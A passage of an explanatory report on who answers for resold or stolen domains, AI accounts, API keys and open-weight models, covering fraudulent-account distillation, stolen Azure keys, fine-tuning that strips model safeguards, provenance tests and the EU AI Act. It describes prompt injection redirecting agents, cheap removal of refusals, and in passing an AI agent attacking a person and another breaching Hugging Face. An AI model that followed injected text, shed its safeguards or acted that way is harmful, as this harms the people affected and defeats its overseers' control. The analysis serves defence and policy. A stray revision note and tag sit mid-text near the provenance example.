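The best evidence concerns how often a system checks who controls a domain. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese looked for "zombies", links between a domain and another service that stay valid after the domain's registration ends. Maven Central checks control of the domain once, when a publisher first claims the matching name. Of the 31,853 such names they studied, 4,842 (about 15 per cent) were zombies. In 214 cases someone published new software after the domain was registered again, though that doesn't prove the software was harmful.

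Web security certificates, which authenticate a site's domain, expire after a fixed time, and only about 2.7 per cent of those for newly registered domains were zombies. Issuers can also revoke a certificate early, but they had revoked only 4.3 per cent of the zombie certificates that were no longer valid. Shorter certificate lifetimes therefore look more dependable than waiting for someone to notice a problem and revoke the certificate.

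The Ethereum Name Service, which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, offers the clearest comparison. Under its older method, which checks the domain once, about 24 per cent of links were zombies. A newer method cannot produce zombies because it checks a record at the domain every time someone uses the link. More than 10,000 of these newer links have stopped working since late 2025 because the record disappeared.

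These checks stop a former owner from keeping control, which would matter if the shop held on to old credentials. They would not have stopped Funnull or "Kris", because a buyer who controls the domain or account passes every check. The zombie counts also don't include domains that owners sold without letting them expire. An identifier for AI agents could have the same weakness if its reputation moved to the buyer.

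Checking the code itself also protects users from a dishonest buyer. With Subresource Integrity, a website stores a fingerprint of an approved script and tells browsers to reject anything different. This works well for a script that stays the same, but it was awkward to use with polyfill.io, which by design sent different code to different browsers. Digital signatures are less useful after a sale. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* criticises WordPress for not requiring signed updates, but a buyer would probably have acquired the signing key too.

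Ginder found that WordPress.org did not tell users about a new owner or review that owner's first changes. Nobody seems to have tested these measures. Such a review would have covered the backdoor in Essential Plugin, which was in the new owner's first change. An attacker who knew about the review could make a few harmless changes first, so the store would have to keep reviewing changes for longer.

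### What the buyer, the seller and the store owed users

Each buyer inherited permission to send code to people who had agreed to something different under the previous owner. Even an honest buyer should tell those people about the sale and ask for their consent again before using the software for a new purpose. The buyers of QuickLens and Essential Plugin instead hid harmful code in routine updates.

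In May 2025 the U.S. Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, though mostly for other conduct. *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* links Funnull to investment scam websites whose American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million. It gives one sentence to the purchase and alteration of a code repository in 2024 and doesn't name polyfill.io. Sanctions freeze assets in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with the target, but they don't compensate anyone. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* reports that some technology companies were slow to act on the sanctions. The reported response to QuickLens and Essential Plugin was removal from the store, in which case an anonymous buyer loses little beyond the purchase price.

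The sellers' obligations are less clear. Ginder points out that the Essential Plugin buyer's background in gambling marketing was public, but that hardly proves bad intentions, and a struggling business can't investigate a buyer as a bank would. It could still announce the sale so that users have a chance to leave. The case against a seller is stronger if they had reason to expect abuse. QuickLens's developer offered it for sale two days after publishing it, which suggests he may have built it to sell, but that alone doesn't show he knew what the buyer would do.

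Stores have more power than sellers after a sale because every update passes through them. WordPress.org closed 31 plugins in a day and changed code on websites it didn't run, so it could presumably also have delayed a new owner's first update. Polyfill.io had no store between it and its users. Betts, who had created the service, could only warn people, and the companies able to block it had never promised its users anything.

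The shop's simplest precaution would be to leave its domain out of the sale and keep renewing it. The recruiter needs the software to rank applicants, but has little legitimate use for a domain that shoppers still write to about their parcels.

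## Who answers for AI accounts, keys and running agents that are resold or stolen?

The shop can keep its domain out of the sale, but the agent may also carry keys to services that other companies run. Suppose the shop had rented its model from Microsoft instead of downloading one. The agent would send an access key, called an API key, with every customer's question. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a key is 52 random letters and numbers, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit over stolen keys.

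A valid key shows that a request comes through a paying customer's account, but not who sent it. The shop, the recruiter and a thief would all get an answer, and the usage would count against the shop's account. Account registration provides a little more information, because Azure customers must give an accurate name, location and contact address. But people can lie on the form, and even accurate details describe whoever opened the account, who may since have sold it.

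### The trade in accounts

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, describes Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. It sold accounts, along with tools for getting past identity checks, to criminals who used them for spam, phishing and extortion. The sales brought in millions of dollars, or at most a few cents per account created, though many accounts probably went unsold. Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure in 2023 and says that fraudulent sign-ups then fell by about 60 per cent.

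AI accounts attract a different kind of reseller, partly because some people can't buy access directly. Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so proxy services, also known as "transfer stations", sell access to these customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), they open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use keys stolen from real customers. A buyer sends a request to the proxy service, which forwards it through one of these accounts and returns Claude's answer, so Anthropic sees only the account.

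One buyer was a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas on the apps, all played by Claude, talking with at least 25,000 real people. The studio advertised the service as fully human. It got access through resellers and a supply of throwaway organisations, so a deceived user would have learned very little from the names on the accounts about who was responsible.

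### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese AI companies

If Anthropic is right, the largest buyers were rival AI developers who wanted Claude's answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

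One proxy network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The registration details were false, so Anthropic looked at how the accounts behaved. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their own systems.

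By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic observed in 2026 | How the company allegedly got access |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Two main pools of fraudulent accounts, the first with nearly 5,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million, May to July | A proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Proxy accounts, some of them in a pool that Alibaba also used |
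| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 fraudulent accounts, used in rotation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | More than 1,500 accounts, through proxy services |
| SenseTime | No figure | Bought saved conversations from data vendors |
| MiniMax | No figure for this period | Ran its own proxy service through a shell company |

At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That averages fewer than 860 a day per account, which a busy customer-service agent could also produce. A reviewer who examined one account at a time might well have found nothing odd.

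These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, and they have changed. In June, Anthropic told two senior US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. The September total is five times as large for a period that partly overlaps. Anthropic may have found more of the traffic, or Alibaba may have made many more exchanges in July. OpenAI, a competitor, has given the general accusation some support by telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

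So far, most of the consequences have been ones Anthropic can impose itself. It has banned the accounts, shared information with other companies and changed Claude to make its answers less useful for training. It also asked the government for help, but Osmonbekov (2026) notes that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at this scale. A ban has little effect when replacement accounts are ready. After Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

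### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to produce images that its rules forbid. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Some of the keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the thieves got all of them, but people sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and criminals run programs that search for them.

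In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group, which it calls Storm-2139, into creators who wrote tools, providers who adapted them and sold access, and users who made images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented. The amended complaint of February 2025 names four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia, who appears to live in Iran, Alan Krysiak in Britain, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. Microsoft accuses them of supplying the tools, stolen keys or both.

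Seven other defendants were users whom Microsoft could identify only by alias or apparent country, if at all. Microsoft accused four of them of making harmful images. The other three apparently made nothing that broke its rules, but it sued them for unauthorized access. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

Microsoft's claims rest partly on the same US hacking law that prosecutors used against the creators of Mirai. Those prosecutors brought no separate charge over the published code, but Microsoft alleges that every defendant, including the toolmakers, helped the others and is liable for the harm. A civil claimant can make this claim more easily than a prosecutor because it has less to prove.

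Microsoft traced the stolen keys to its own customers, who were the victims. It needed other evidence to find the thieves, and some of it came from the thieves' own group. In January 2025 the public learned that a judge had let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, as Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records. People on the group's channels began guessing who the unnamed defendants were, and one posted a link to what seemed to be Yadegarnia's LinkedIn profile. Several suspected members e-mailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame somebody else.

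The seizure is still the main result. In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere. In its list of cases, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft says the seizure cut off the group's income but mentions no arrest or judgment. The list does include prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt for people who sold phishing kits. All four named defendants in the Storm-2139 case seem to live outside the United States, so Microsoft might struggle to collect damages even if it wins.

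### What the terms allow

Under the customer agreement that Microsoft quotes in its complaint, Azure licences are for the customer's "own use and business purposes". Customers can't transfer them unless the agreement or the law expressly allows it, and can't rent, lease or lend the service or use it to host services for others. So the shop would normally have to leave its Azure access out of the sale.

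If the shop forgot to cancel the old key, it could be held responsible for what the recruiter did with it. The agreement makes the customer responsible for any use that breaks the rules. One rule, in Microsoft's code of conduct, forbids using the company's generative AI without appropriate human oversight to make decisions that may seriously affect somebody's employment opportunities. A recruiter that let the agent reject applicants on its own would probably break this rule, and Microsoft's records would list the shop as the customer. Microsoft usually e-mails a customer about confirmed abuse and gives them a chance to fix it, but it can suspend the account if they don't.

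Anthropic treats unauthorised resale and use from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran, as possible signs of abuse. In either case it can require the account's user to prove their identity, and it bans the account if they fail. Microsoft asks for contact details at the start and restricts who may use the Azure OpenAI Service.

When an account changes hands, an identity check triggered by suspicious use can catch a new user who isn't named on the original form. But it might miss the recruiter, an ordinary business in the same country that sends a modest number of requests. The model company has little reason to check an account that one honest company sells to another.

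### Who pays when a thief uses the key

Microsoft's agreement is less clear about thieves. It requires the customer to "control access to, and use of" the service by its end users. Someone who borrowed a key from the shop would be an end user, but the term is a poor fit for a thief who copied the key, even though only the shop could have kept it secret.

In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft treats the customers whose keys were stolen as victims. It also counts the value of the stolen service among its own losses, which suggests it thinks the thieves should pay for it. A company suing criminals has good reason to take that position, but doing so doesn't commit Microsoft to waiving charges for the next customer whose key is stolen. Negligence law determines whether that customer also owes anything to the people in the images.

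The customer's share of the blame should depend on how it lost the key. Microsoft advises customers to check code for keys before publishing it, replace keys regularly and, for important systems, switch to a sign-in method that ties access to particular identities and roles. A customer that posted its key on a public website ignored simple advice. But most Azure services use keys by default, so it seems harsh to blame a customer just for using one.

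Sometimes the customer never had a chance to protect the key. In break-ins that Anthropic attributes to suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, the attackers stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An investigator at the retailer who traced the AI requests to an account would have reached the company whose key was stolen.

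### What each party could see

The owner of that key could probably have noticed the theft from its usage figures, if the attackers made many more requests than its software normally did. The vendor's access logs may have recorded the break-in, but the vendor couldn't see how the key was used afterwards. The model company was in the best position to recognise an attack because it received the requests, though it would still have had to work out whether its customer or an intruder was carrying it out.

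To detect abuse on Azure, Microsoft stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days and labels each request with the customer's account resource, so a thief's requests appear under the victim's account. Employees can read stored prompts and answers only after an automatic system has flagged them, and some approved customers, often those that handle confidential data, can turn the storage off. A customer that discovers a theft after two months may find the most useful evidence gone, unless Microsoft has already kept it for an investigation.

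An intruder can also redirect an agent without stealing its key, while the owner keeps the account, the domain and the server. In this method, called prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in web pages, e-mails or documents, and agents that read them sometimes follow the text as if it came from their owner. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic attackers in 2026 and names OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, as one of the targets.

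The owner of a redirected agent can see what it did if the harness logs its actions, but the log may not show why. The supplier of the harness might know about the weakness from other customers, but it probably can't see the attack if the agent runs on the owner's machine. The model company is likely to receive the planted text, because the model has to read it, but the company doesn't know what the owner wants. An instruction to forward a folder of invoices could be an attack or routine work at an accounting firm.

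Suppliers can redirect agents too. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of secretly sending Claude the requests of selected users who ran DeepSeek's model in coding agents. Moonshot allegedly did much the same with almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days. Both companies allegedly saved Claude's answers to train their own models. The requests also contained customers' data, including, in one case, working passwords for a Russian government database.

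Each party's records would have been incomplete. The user would have logged a model that hadn't produced the answer. Anthropic would have had the request and the answer, but under a fraudulent account. Only the company in the middle could have matched the user's records to Anthropic's, and it had a reason not to. If the recruiter's agent had run on such a service, the recruiter could have kept careful records and still given a rejected applicant the wrong model's name.

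Resellers in the ordinary account trade can also hold the most complete record. The Storm-2139 software logged its users' prompts as it passed them to Microsoft. As with the SmokeLoader botnet, an investigator may learn more from the reseller's server than from the company whose service was abused.

### Identity checks and their costs

Identity checks are most useful against people who open accounts in bulk. If each replacement account needed a different real person, Alibaba could not have moved so easily from one pool of accounts to the next. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which it found were the most common routes for fraud.

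The argument for checks is stronger where the use itself is hard to judge. Anthropic describes researchers whose work on toxins could lead to painkillers or to weapons, and concludes that an automatic filter can't reliably tell which they intend. It therefore wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This seems reasonable for a small number of specialists, but would be much harder to justify for somebody who wants help with a cover letter.

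Identity documents are also valuable to thieves. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from one technology company. Every AI company that collects passports gives thieves another place to steal them, and resellers could use the stolen documents to open more false accounts.

Some innocent people will fail a check because they lack an accepted document or live in the wrong country, and some of them will turn to a proxy service. These services often save users' conversations without telling them, and some sell the conversations to AI developers. A rule meant to make users traceable can therefore push them to a company that hides them from the model developer and records what they write.

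Checks also raise the price of an account that has passed one. Something similar happened with code-signing certificates, which identify software as coming from a verified publisher. A group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest obtained such certificates by fraud and sold them to criminals, who used them to make malware look legitimate. Internet Cases reports that a court barred the group from trading in the certificates. Microsoft says in *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) that it removed fraudulent accounts and strengthened its verification, and that the sellers then tried to move their customers to another signing service. If one AI company checks its customers carefully and a competitor doesn't, resellers will presumably try to move their customers to the competitor.

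A sensible compromise is to verify most customers lightly and ask more of those who make very large numbers of requests, show signs of reselling or want dangerous capabilities. The company should also check again when use of an account changes sharply, because the account stays verified even if its owner sells the password. These checks would have done little to stop Storm-2139, whose users had keys that belonged to genuine American companies.

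## How far can an open-weight model be repurposed, and can the result be traced?

The shop downloaded its model, so the agent runs without a model company's key, and there is no account for a model company to suspend. This avoids most of the problems with resold keys, but it also means the model's developer has probably never heard of the shop or the recruiter.

### How fine-tuning works

A model's weights are often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples, which for the shop were old customer chats. For each chat, a program compared the model's predicted reply with the one its staff wrote, then changed the weights slightly to make the staff's reply more likely.

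Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in a model, takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Models store many of their weights in large tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might instead train a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 table, multiply them together and add the result to the original. The two small tables hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many.

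The shop's add-on can stay in a separate file, which the recruiter could delete before training its own add-on on past hiring decisions. If the shop had merged the add-on into the main weights, the recruiter would get a single file that looked like any other model.

The recruiter might not need to train the model, since new instructions are often enough to adapt a general model to a new task. Fine-tuning matters more when somebody wants the model to do things its developer trained it to refuse.

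### Why nobody can recall the weights

The developer of a closed model can see who is using it, change it or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that runs on the downloader's own machine without contacting the developer. As Adam Hadley writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism research journal published at West Point, such a model has no account, no logging and no provider that could withdraw access. The developer can delete the file from its page or publish a safer version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only after finding out about a breach.

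Moonshot AI began offering its Kimi K3 model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. British and American government testers examined the online version and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a test attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Before it published the weights, Moonshot could have fixed such a problem for every user. Afterwards, it could fix only its own service, and people running their own copies would get the fix only if they downloaded a new version.

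Because very large models need expensive hardware, many people rent access to open ones from a hosting company, which can see their requests and cut them off. Hadley wants safety obligations to extend to these hosts. That would restore some control over a model on the scale of Kimi K3, but wouldn't help with a small model running on somebody's laptop.

### How little training removes a model's refusals

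By 2023, researchers had shown that safeguards were easy to remove. CTC Sentinel recounts that fine-tuning one commercial model on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars, removed its safeguards. In another experiment, LoRA training on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1 per cent.

In *TamperBench*, the most systematic recent test, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of tampering with each of 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened. For each combination of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They set this limit because a model that complies with harmful requests is of little use to a criminal if it can no longer reason well. They scored answers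 to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

After tampering, all 21 models reached at least 0.74. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already unusually permissive, went from 0.64 to 0.90. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all ended between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, 64 harmful examples took Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so size offered no obvious protection. These are worst cases from a long search, and a first attempt would probably do less damage.

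Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. After such training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average. The shop may therefore have weakened its model's safeguards just by training it on messages about parcels, and the recruiter would have no reason to suspect this. But those safeguards mostly cover requests such as instructions for making weapons, so even a model with intact safeguards might rank job applicants unfairly.

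Anyone who wants a model without safeguards can also download one that somebody else has already altered. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, sent requests for help with terrorism to two such models from public repositories, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of them. Across all 27 models in the test, 57 per cent of answers were full refusals. Comparing these figures doesn't show how much the alterations changed the two models, because the average covers many models besides the two originals.

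All this takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, far below the one-third threshold at which EU guidance treats whoever modifies a model as a new provider.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to harden a model before release. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, many report that their safeguards survive thousands of fine-tuning steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights), but even the best defences last only several hundred when other teams attack the same models. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood a determined attack while leaving the model useful. One model, hardened with a method called TAR, reduced the worst harm score by 0.12, but it scored only 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version,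 partly because it had stopped following the answer format.

Some defences did better against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this might help an honest business whose training data contains a few harmful examples, even if it can't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

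The most durable defence so far is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data. A little further training can undo a model's refusals, but a model that never learned the information has to be taught it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering beat the other defences in every comparison but one. Attacks that altered the model's internal calculations as it ran were also surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions.

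Filtering has to happen before the main training, so it can't repair a model that is already public. It also works only for knowledge that the model's legitimate uses don't require. A customer-service model has to write persuasive e-mails, and a fraudster can use the same skill. Filtering also doesn't help much if the user supplies the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine.

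Filtering a model's pretraining data may also be cheap to reverse in specialised models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses. The researchers put the cost of recovering that ability by training on the excluded data at about $50 for a single run. That covers only the computing, and an attacker would also need the data and some expertise. The paper still calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

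### How many derivatives exist

Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, held more than three million of them in late 2026. More than 170,000 were derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. It said Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000, but the company may be counting models on other sites too.

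These totals are a poor measure of how many people have given a model a new purpose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights, even if somebody has only compressed it to run on a smaller computer. Most uploads also attract little interest. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that in the first seven months of 2026, 85.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. But some derivatives are major releases. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters published in those months were adapted from Chinese ones.

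Tracing a model family usually starts with the model card, where an uploader describes the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used cards and other metadata to link IBM's Granite 3.1 to 146 descendants. This method depends on uploaders naming the parent model. Omissions are hard to count because a derivative with no stated parent looks like an original model. Private copies, such as the shop's, don't appear on the site.

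### How to test for a parent

Suppose a rejected applicant's lawyer suspects that the recruiter's model is derived from Qwen. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the new version should still resemble the original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test based on this resemblance that doesn't require the weights.

The tester first sends the same prompts to the recruiter's model and to Qwen, and counts how often their outputs match. Any two competent models will sometimes give the same output, so the tester also compares the recruiter's model with several unrelated models, called controls, in the same way. If the recruiter's model matches Qwen significantly more often than it matches the closest control, it probably descends from Qwen.

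For example, the recruiter's model might match Qwen on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 480. If both had the same underlying rate of agreement with Qwen, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

That draft misreads the comparison, because the recruiter's model is being matched against both Qwen and the control. This is the corrected final version.

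<rewritten>
For example, the recruiter's model might match Qwen on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 480. If its underlying rate of agreement with both were the same, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. With 500 matches against 480, a gap at least as large would occur by chance nearly one time in five, and the tester should draw no conclusion. With controls, the tester doesn't need a fixed threshold, which would be difficult to choose because similarity depends on the amount of fine-tuning and the task.

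The paper tested the method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. When the test identified a parent, it was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants. If a lawyer tested hundreds of companies' models at random, a larger share of the matches would be false, because fewer of the models would be related. A match is better used as a reason to ask for documents than as the only evidence in court.

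A tester who has both sets of weights can compare them position by position. Separately trained models normally start from different random numbers, so their weights have little in common, whereas a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent at nearly every position. Somebody can disguise a copy by rearranging its internal units without changing what it does, although a careful tester can look for features that survive the rearrangement. Getting the suspected copy's weights is usually harder, since the recruiter is unlikely to hand them over without a court order.

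Long retraining can erase enough of the resemblance that neither comparison works. A model distilled from Qwen, meaning trained on its answers, may match Qwen's outputs without containing any of its weights, so the output test could mistake it for a modified copy of Qwen. If a service secretly forwards requests to another company's model, the tester ends up comparing that model's answers instead.

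### Finding the person who changed it

Even a perfect test would show only that the recruiter's model came from Qwen. Thousands of people may have downloaded the same file, and the test can't identify which of them altered it.

In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two criminal chatbots that sellers offered under the name WormGPT, and got both to reveal their hidden instructions. One set of instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The other chatbot used Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Cato could name both underlying models but knew the sellers only by their forum usernames. xAI could at least look for the account behind the Grok chatbot and close it, whereas Mistral had no account to close. The more promising leads to the Mixtral seller were the forum, the payments and the server, as in the botnet cases.

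Leaked weights are sometimes easier to trace, because fewer people had them. Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but couldn't reach those on private computers. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and said it was a retrained version of Meta's Llama 2.

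Mensch also said that the leaked file carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the model. If a developer gives each customer a differently marked copy, a leaked copy can be traced to the customer it came from. This doesn't work for a public release, because everyone gets the same file. Even with a leaked copy, the mark doesn't identify the people who download and fine-tune it, and whether the developer owes anything to anyone those people harm is a question for liability law.

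### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open models point to people whom commercial developers might never serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. They don't have to worry that a foreign company will raise its prices or withdraw the service.

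Competition is another reason. 凤凰网 reports that on a software engineering test in Hugging Face's autumn report, the open model GLM-5.3 solved 69 per cent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 per cent. Each task cost an average of $3.99 with GLM and $13.41 with Claude. Customers who dislike one host can also move an open model to another.

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims too. Hossain and colleagues could test the hardened models because they had the weights. At the latest meetings of three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones three to one. But none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full training data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for, so an outsider may be unable to find out why a model behaves as it does.

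Hadley objects mainly that a release can't be undone. A developer can correct a mistake in a closed model the next day, but a dangerous open model stays available to anyone who saved it. He wants developers to test, before publishing the weights, how easily someone can remove the safeguards. This seems a reasonable minimum, but the TamperBench results suggest that most models would fail a strict test, so requiring a pass could amount to a ban on open release.

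The United States considered a ban in the summer of 2026. At about the same time, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, helped contain a break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent (Udinmwen, 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*). By September the government had decided against a ban, according to Mozilla.

The argument that open release breaks the chain of responsibility is strongest for anonymous users. Without an account, there may be no record linking the person who altered a model to the harm it caused. Providers of closed models keep such records, but resellers and stolen keys, described earlier, can cause those records to identify the wrong person. The argument is much weaker for businesses like the shop and the recruiter, which have contracts, invoices and registered offices. An applicant who wants to complain about a ranking needs to find the recruiter,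 whichever company trained the original model.

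## When do regulatory duties pass to whoever modifies or acquires a system?

Once the rejected applicant has found the recruiter, they may want to know whether anyone tested the agent before it began ranking people. The EU AI Act makes testing one of the duties of a high-risk system's provider. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The shop never had these duties because answering questions about late parcels isn't on the list. Now that the agent ranks job applicants, which is a listed use, Article 25 of the Act determines who has them.

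### The three triggers in Article 25

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes *Article 25* as amended up to July 2026. Under this article, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market or in service if it puts its name or trademark on the system, although a contract may divide the obligations differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies such a system and the system stays high-risk. Anyone who gives a system that was not high-risk a new intended purpose that makes it high-risk also becomes its provider.

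The change-of-purpose rule applies to the recruiter. The shop had put the agent into service, a term that includes building a system for one's own use, and the recruiter then gave it a purpose listed in Annex III. Rewriting the instructions was enough to do this. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a company that rents a general-purpose chat system and uses a prompt template to turn it into a CV-filtering tool. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or advised the project.

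As provider, the recruiter must manage the system's risks, check its data, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and make sure the system is accurate enough. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets these requirements, and register it in an EU database.

The recruiter probably can't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its staff make the final decision and the agent only does preparatory work. The Act lets a provider classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and it is hard to see how an agent could rank applicants without profiling them. CERRE notes that national authorities can also overrule a provider's own classification.

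The own-name and modification rules become important if the recruiter later sells its ranking agent to somebody else.

| What the next owner does with the ranking agent | Likely position under Article 25 |
|---|---|
| Uses it unchanged, under the recruiter's name | Deployer only; the recruiter remains the provider |
| Puts its own name on it | Provider, though a contract may divide the obligations |
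| Adds a feature that scores video interviews | Provider, if the recruiter's assessment did not foresee the change |
| Sets it to marking university exams | Provider, because the purpose has moved to another listed use |
| Buys the whole recruitment company | No change; the same company remains the provider |

Buying a system does not by itself transfer the provider's duties to the buyer. If the recruiter sells the agent and then closes down, a buyer who changes nothing is the deployer of a system whose provider no longer exists. Deployers have their own duties, such as keeping logs, but nobody would be left to update the technical documentation or correct a design fault. One way to narrow this gap is CERRE's proposal that official guidance list the kinds of change that might affect a system's compliance, including transfers of control between provider and deployer. If the Commission agreed,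 some sales might count as substantial modifications even though the software stayed the same.

### What the shop still owes

When the recruiter becomes the provider, the shop stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". If the shop keeps a second copy for its own customers, it remains the provider of that copy.

Article 25 also requires the shop, as the first provider, to cooperate closely with the new one and give it the information, technical access and other assistance it reasonably needs. The 2026 amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, specify that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. For example, the shop could tell the recruiter that it trained the model on chats about parcels and never tested it on CVs. The duty doesn't override trade secrets or confidentiality.

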